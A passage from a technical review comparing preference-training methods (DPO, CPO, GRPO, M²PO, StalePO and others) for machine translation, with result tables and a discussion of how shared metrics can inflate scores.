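DPO made the model slightly worse. Adding the imitation term to the DPO loss improved results significantly, so the reference policy was probably not the cause. The quality of the rejected translations also mattered. When Xu, Sharaf and colleagues replaced them with copies of the preferred translation that had words deleted or swapped, CPO's KIWI-XXL score for translation from English fell from 85.74 to 83.13, which suggests that a policy learns little from rejecting errors it would never make.

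Uhlig and colleagues introduced Direct Quality Optimization, which is iterative DPO with CometKiwi as the judge. Their main model was small, with 500 million parameters, and translated from English into 30 languages. In each of five rounds, it produced 65 translations of each of 8,000 sentences. The best translation became the preferred one, and a randomly chosen worse one became the rejected one. These translations covered only five of the 30 languages: Chinese, German, Hindi, Russian and Spanish.

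Translation quality improved in all 30 languages. On a standard test set, the average BLEURT score (where 1 is roughly perfect) rose from 0.723 to 0.738 in the five training languages and from 0.769 to 0.787 in the other 25. BLEU also rose in every language except Hindi. Some of this improvement could come from skills that apply to any language, such as translating the full text, but the model also improved at conventions specific to languages outside the training set. For example, Latvian respells foreign names, so George Clooney becomes Džordžs Klūnijs. The original model did this occasionally, and the trained model did it almost always.

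The model could not have learned the Latvian rule from any of the five training languages. Uhlig and colleagues suggest that it had learned both good and bad practice from its original data, and that preference training shifted it towards the good. That fits the formula for the optimal policy, which reweights outputs the starting model can already produce. In a separate test on a 1.3-billion-parameter English–German model, translations improved, but the model predicted its own training data less well, with perplexity rising from 7.2 to 9.4.

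### Offline training beside GRPO

None of these early studies compared DPO with online reinforcement learning. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *M²PO*, using GemmaX2, a 9-billion-parameter translation model, on English paired with Chinese, German and Japanese. The M²PO method trains offline on about 20,000 sentences, each with four translations from GemmaX2 and four from GPT-4o-mini.

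M²PO's reward starts with the KIWI-XXL score and multiplies it by a faithfulness factor. GPT-4o-mini sets this factor by sorting each translation into one of four classes, from a full match with the source (1.0) to no match (0.1). The reward also includes the policy's own average log-probability per token, whose weight grows from 10% to 90% during training. M²PO then pairs the best translation with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on. It trains on all four pairs with the CPO loss and an additional ranking loss.

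The table gives XCOMET scores and coverage, which is Gemini 2.0 Flash's estimate of how much of the source's content the translation keeps. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that uses the probabilities of whole responses instead of those of single tokens.

| Method | Reward or labels | Coverage | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 96.09 | 87.16 |
| DPO | KIWI-XXL | 96.91 | 88.48 |
| CPO | KIWI-XXL | 97.13 | 88.59 |
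| GRPO | KIWI-XXL | 97.14 | 89.01 |
| GSPO | KIWI-XXL | 97.35 | 88.94 |
| GRPO | Combined | 97.55 | 89.15 |
| GSPO | Combined | 97.76 | 89.28 |
| M²PO with the DPO loss | Combined | 97.54 | 89.15 |
| M²PO | Combined | 97.87 | 89.67 |

Here plain DPO clearly improved the model and came close to CPO, so DPO's failure on ALMA does not show that it is unsuited to translation. With KIWI-XXL as the only judge, GRPO did slightly better than DPO or CPO. With the combined reward, M²PO did best, and GRPO and GSPO took eight times as long to train.

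M²PO's lead over the online methods may come partly from its training data. Half of its translations came from GPT-4o-mini, while GRPO and GSPO train on the policy's own translations. When Wang and colleagues ran M²PO using only GemmaX2's own translations, with an open model as the faithfulness judge, it scored 97.37 for coverage and 89.16 on XCOMET, almost the same as GRPO with the combined reward.

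Offline training may do so well here because little exploration is needed. GemmaX2 already preserved 96% of the content before training, and for most sentences a handful of samples probably includes a good translation. The CroCo experiment, in which offline DPO did better than online DPO in Danish, also used a model that sampled many responses before training.

### Literary translation

The comparison came out differently in literary translation, where metaphors and tone leave the translator more freedom. In *Better Literary Translation*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to translate sentences from English novels into Chinese. To create the data, a much larger Qwen3 model translated each sentence and then revised it for up to eight rounds. In each round, the large model wrote one revision for fluent Chinese and another for literary effect, then merged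 the two and scored the result. The researchers used the best versions for SFT and paired any two versions of the same sentence that had different scores, which gave about 180,000 preference pairs.

All the methods below started from the same SFT model. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy and divides log-probabilities by length. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the translations out of 100.

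| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 65.74 |
| SimPO | 62.62 |
| DPO | 63.39 |
| CPO | 63.67 |
| GRPO, learned reward model only | 64.48 |
| GRPO, BLEU only | 65.49 |
| GRPO, reward model and BLEU | 67.25 |

All three DPO-type losses made the model worse, while GRPO with the full reward made it better. Lin, Zhu and colleagues credit the explicit reward model and GRPO's online exploration for the difference. But GRPO with the reward model alone also fell below SFT. It also needed BLEU in the reward, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and the DPO-type losses had no comparable signal. CPO's imitation term comes closest, but it imitates the preferred translation in every pair, even when both are mediocre.

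The training settings may also have hurt DPO. The DPO-type runs made three passes through the pairs with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the rate for GRPO. That could easily cause the over-optimisation described earlier. The pairs were also difficult. In the held-out set, more than half differed by less than a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, and the reward model ranked only 69% of these correctly. DPO treats such a near-tie as a full preference. It also trained on versions that another model wrote.

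GRPO still beats DPO by 1.1 points when the same pairs are the only source of preferences for both. This is some evidence for using a reward model with fresh sampling, but much weaker evidence than the headline gap of almost 4 points.

### Corrections of an older system

Translation companies collect preference data as a by-product of their work. A system drafts a translation, a person corrects it, and the correction and the draft form a preference pair. The pairs go out of date when the company replaces the system. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) studied this at Amazon with GPT-OSS, a 120-billion-parameter model whose translations were better overall than the old corrections. The corrections were still better in a few respects, such as following the house style.

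Dhaipule and colleagues trained on about 24,000 English-to-Hindi corrections that another model had selected for style and punctuation, and 10,000 unselected corrections into Turkish. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran seven separate checks on each test sentence, including accuracy, terminology, style and fluency. In Hindi, DPO lowered the share of sentences that passed all seven by 0.4 percentage points, well within the variation between runs, while SFT on the corrections raised it by 1.8. In Turkish, DPO lowered the share by 0.2 points. Each method was tuned separately, so a careless choice of β probably does not explain DPO's failure.

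StalePO, their alternative, treats the corrections as a source of contrast and not as a target. Write r_w and r_l for the implicit rewards of the correction and the draft. The main part of the loss is

σ(r_w) − σ(r_w − r_l)

Both rewards start at zero, where a gradient step lowers only r_l. As a gap opens between them, the first term also pushes r_w down. The method therefore deliberately lowers the preferred response's probability, which other researchers try to prevent. To control where the lost probability goes, StalePO adds a penalty whenever the model's own original translation becomes less likely than it was. It also adds a KL penalty at every token, which keeps each next-word distribution close to the starting model's.

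The full method raised the share of sentences that passed every check by 14.9 points in Hindi and 4.6 in Turkish. In Hindi, the downward push alone added only 0.6 points, and the push with the first penalty added 7.4. The share of Hindi sentences that passed the accuracy check fell by 5.4 points, mostly because the model left more words untranslated or oversimplified.

A mismatch between the pairs and the policy can therefore make offline DPO fail even at 120 billion parameters. Dhaipule and colleagues did not test online methods, which they rule out as impractical for a system that translates millions of segments a month, so their results do not show that a company has to rely on old pairs. An AI judge like the one in their evaluation could label fresh translations, at a cost.

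### What recent systems use

Developers of recent translation models have not settled on one method. M²PO, from Alibaba, and StalePO are both offline methods. Lin, Zhu and colleagues at Amazon Web Services chose SFT followed by GRPO with a small reward model. They describe two other literary translation systems, DeepTrans and ExTrans, which use reinforcement learning with a large language model as the judge. Both also generate long reasoning before translating, which can make a translation take up to ten times as long.

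Some systems use a metric after training, whether or not they also use one during training. The model generates several candidate translations of each sentence, and quality estimation or minimum Bayes risk decoding picks one. This re-ranking is common enough in competitions to affect the results. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, caution that automatic scores may favour entries that use it.

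### When a metric picks the pairs and scores the result

The same bias can affect preference training. If one metric both labels the pairs and evaluates the policy, a higher score may mean that the translations are better, or only that the policy has learned what the metric rewards. The problem is older than language models. *Removing Biases from Trainable MT Metrics by Using Self-Training* (2015) describes how a system tuned on a metric that penalises omissions more than additions produces very long translations.

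Yang, Chen and colleagues recorded a clear case. BLEURT had ranked their pairs, and they varied β for Chinese to English:

| β | BLEURT | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.3 | 77.0 | 16.4 |
| 0.9 | 61.8 | 77.9 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 63.3 | 77.7 | 16.4 |
| 0.5 | 64.0 | 76.1 | 14.3 |
| 0.3 | 64.8 | 73.5 | 11.8 |
| 0.1 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 9.9 |

Models trained with a small β had started to repeat themselves, but BLEURT did not penalise the repetition, and β = 0.3 was the best setting by BLEURT alone. This is the same kind of over-optimisation seen in the Reddit summaries, and it showed up only in metrics that had not been used to choose the pairs.

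However, a second metric is not always enough. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect, which it calls metric interference, in minimum Bayes risk decoding from English to Chinese. Using COMET to pick from 20 candidates raised the average COMET score by 1.2 points. A gain of that size would normally mean people prefer the new translations more than 90% of the time. But BLEU fell by more than 4 points, and BLEURT fell slightly. About a third of the sentences caused the disagreement between COMET and a word-overlap metric.

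They then used BLEURT to pick the translations and found that COMET scores became inflated too, though less so. Neural metrics are trained on similar human ratings and often share an architecture, so they make similar errors. The inflation also appeared when Pombal and colleagues compared COMET with human scores. They expect preference training to distort scores less than decoding does, because the metric affects the translations only indirectly, but they did not test this. They did test another indirect use, choosing training data. Each metric's highest score went to the model trained on data selected by that metric or a closely related one. Most metrics still rated the selected data as better than random data.

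Many researchers now use different metrics to select translations and to evaluate them. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses one version of CometKiwi only for selection and five other metrics for evaluation, along with human ratings for English to Japanese. One of the five, XCOMET, belongs to the same family as CometKiwi, so agreement between those two is weaker evidence than agreement with BLEU or human raters.

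Xu, Sharaf and colleagues checked for metric bias, because KIWI-XXL and XCOMET had both chosen their training pairs and scored the results. When they retrained with pairs chosen by only one of the two metrics, the scores on both rose by similar amounts. Scores on BLEURT, which is outside the COMET family, also rose. These checks are useful, though work by Pombal and colleagues suggests that none of these metrics is fully independent of the others. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues also argue that DPO and SFT used the same pairs without gaining from any bias. This argument is weak, because a method that fits its pairs more effectively could learn both real improvements and the metric's errors.

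Some of those errors are systematic. Wang and colleagues found that quality estimation models often give high scores to fluent translations that leave something out. In one example, a German instruction asks people to recycle only completely emptied containers. GemmaX2's translation dropped both "only" and "completely" and scored 69.4 on KIWI-XXL, while a more faithful but clumsier one scored 45.5. DPO on such a pair would teach the policy to omit content. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) traces biases in metrics to the tests researchers use to choose between them. It finds that the standard WMT test favours metrics that put faithfulness ahead of fluency. Both findings can hold, because a metric may rank whole systems by faithfulness and still miss a dropped word in a fluent sentence.

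Comparing translations with human references does not solve the problem either. In the Hindi experiment, the references were the old corrections. SFT raised BLEU from 37.4 to 45.8 and StalePO lowered it to 36.4, the reverse of their order on the seven checks. StalePO had learned the everyday words that the style guide required, and its BLEU score fell because the corrections used formal vocabulary. A fall in BLEU can therefore mean damage, as it did with BLOOMZ, or improvement, as it did here.

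Human evaluation is the only way to tell these cases apart, and four of the six preference-training studies include one.

| Method | Translations people judged | Starting model | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 400 sentences, Chinese to English | 4.86 out of 6 | 5.16 out of 6 |
| Direct Quality Optimization | 100 segments, English to Japanese | 6.26 penalty points | 5.22 penalty points |
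| Direct Quality Optimization | 100 segments, English to Lithuanian | 6.40 penalty points | 5.03 penalty points |
| M²PO | 450 sentences, English to Chinese, German and Japanese | 3.53 out of 5 | 4.37 out of 5 |
| StalePO | 2,000 segments, English to Hindi | Not published | 13.8 points more pass all checks |

Human raters confirmed an improvement in every case. The result for Direct Quality Optimization is especially convincing because professional translators marked individual errors in two languages that the training did not include, and both differences are statistically significant. CPO's gain is more modest than its metrics suggest. In Chinese-to-English translation, where KIWI-XXL had risen most among the languages translated into English, raters preferred the new translation for 37.5% of sentences and the old one for 22.2%, with ties in the rest.

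The human evaluations do not show whether reinforcement learning would have done better. Raters of M²PO saw translations from the starting model and GPT-4o-mini but none from GRPO or GSPO, and the literary study, where GRPO won, had no human raters. M²PO's lead of 0.4 to 0.5 XCOMET points over the online methods therefore rests on a metric closely related to the one in the reward. All the methods trained on that reward, but the feedback loop suspected in the CroCo experiment would affect only the online methods.
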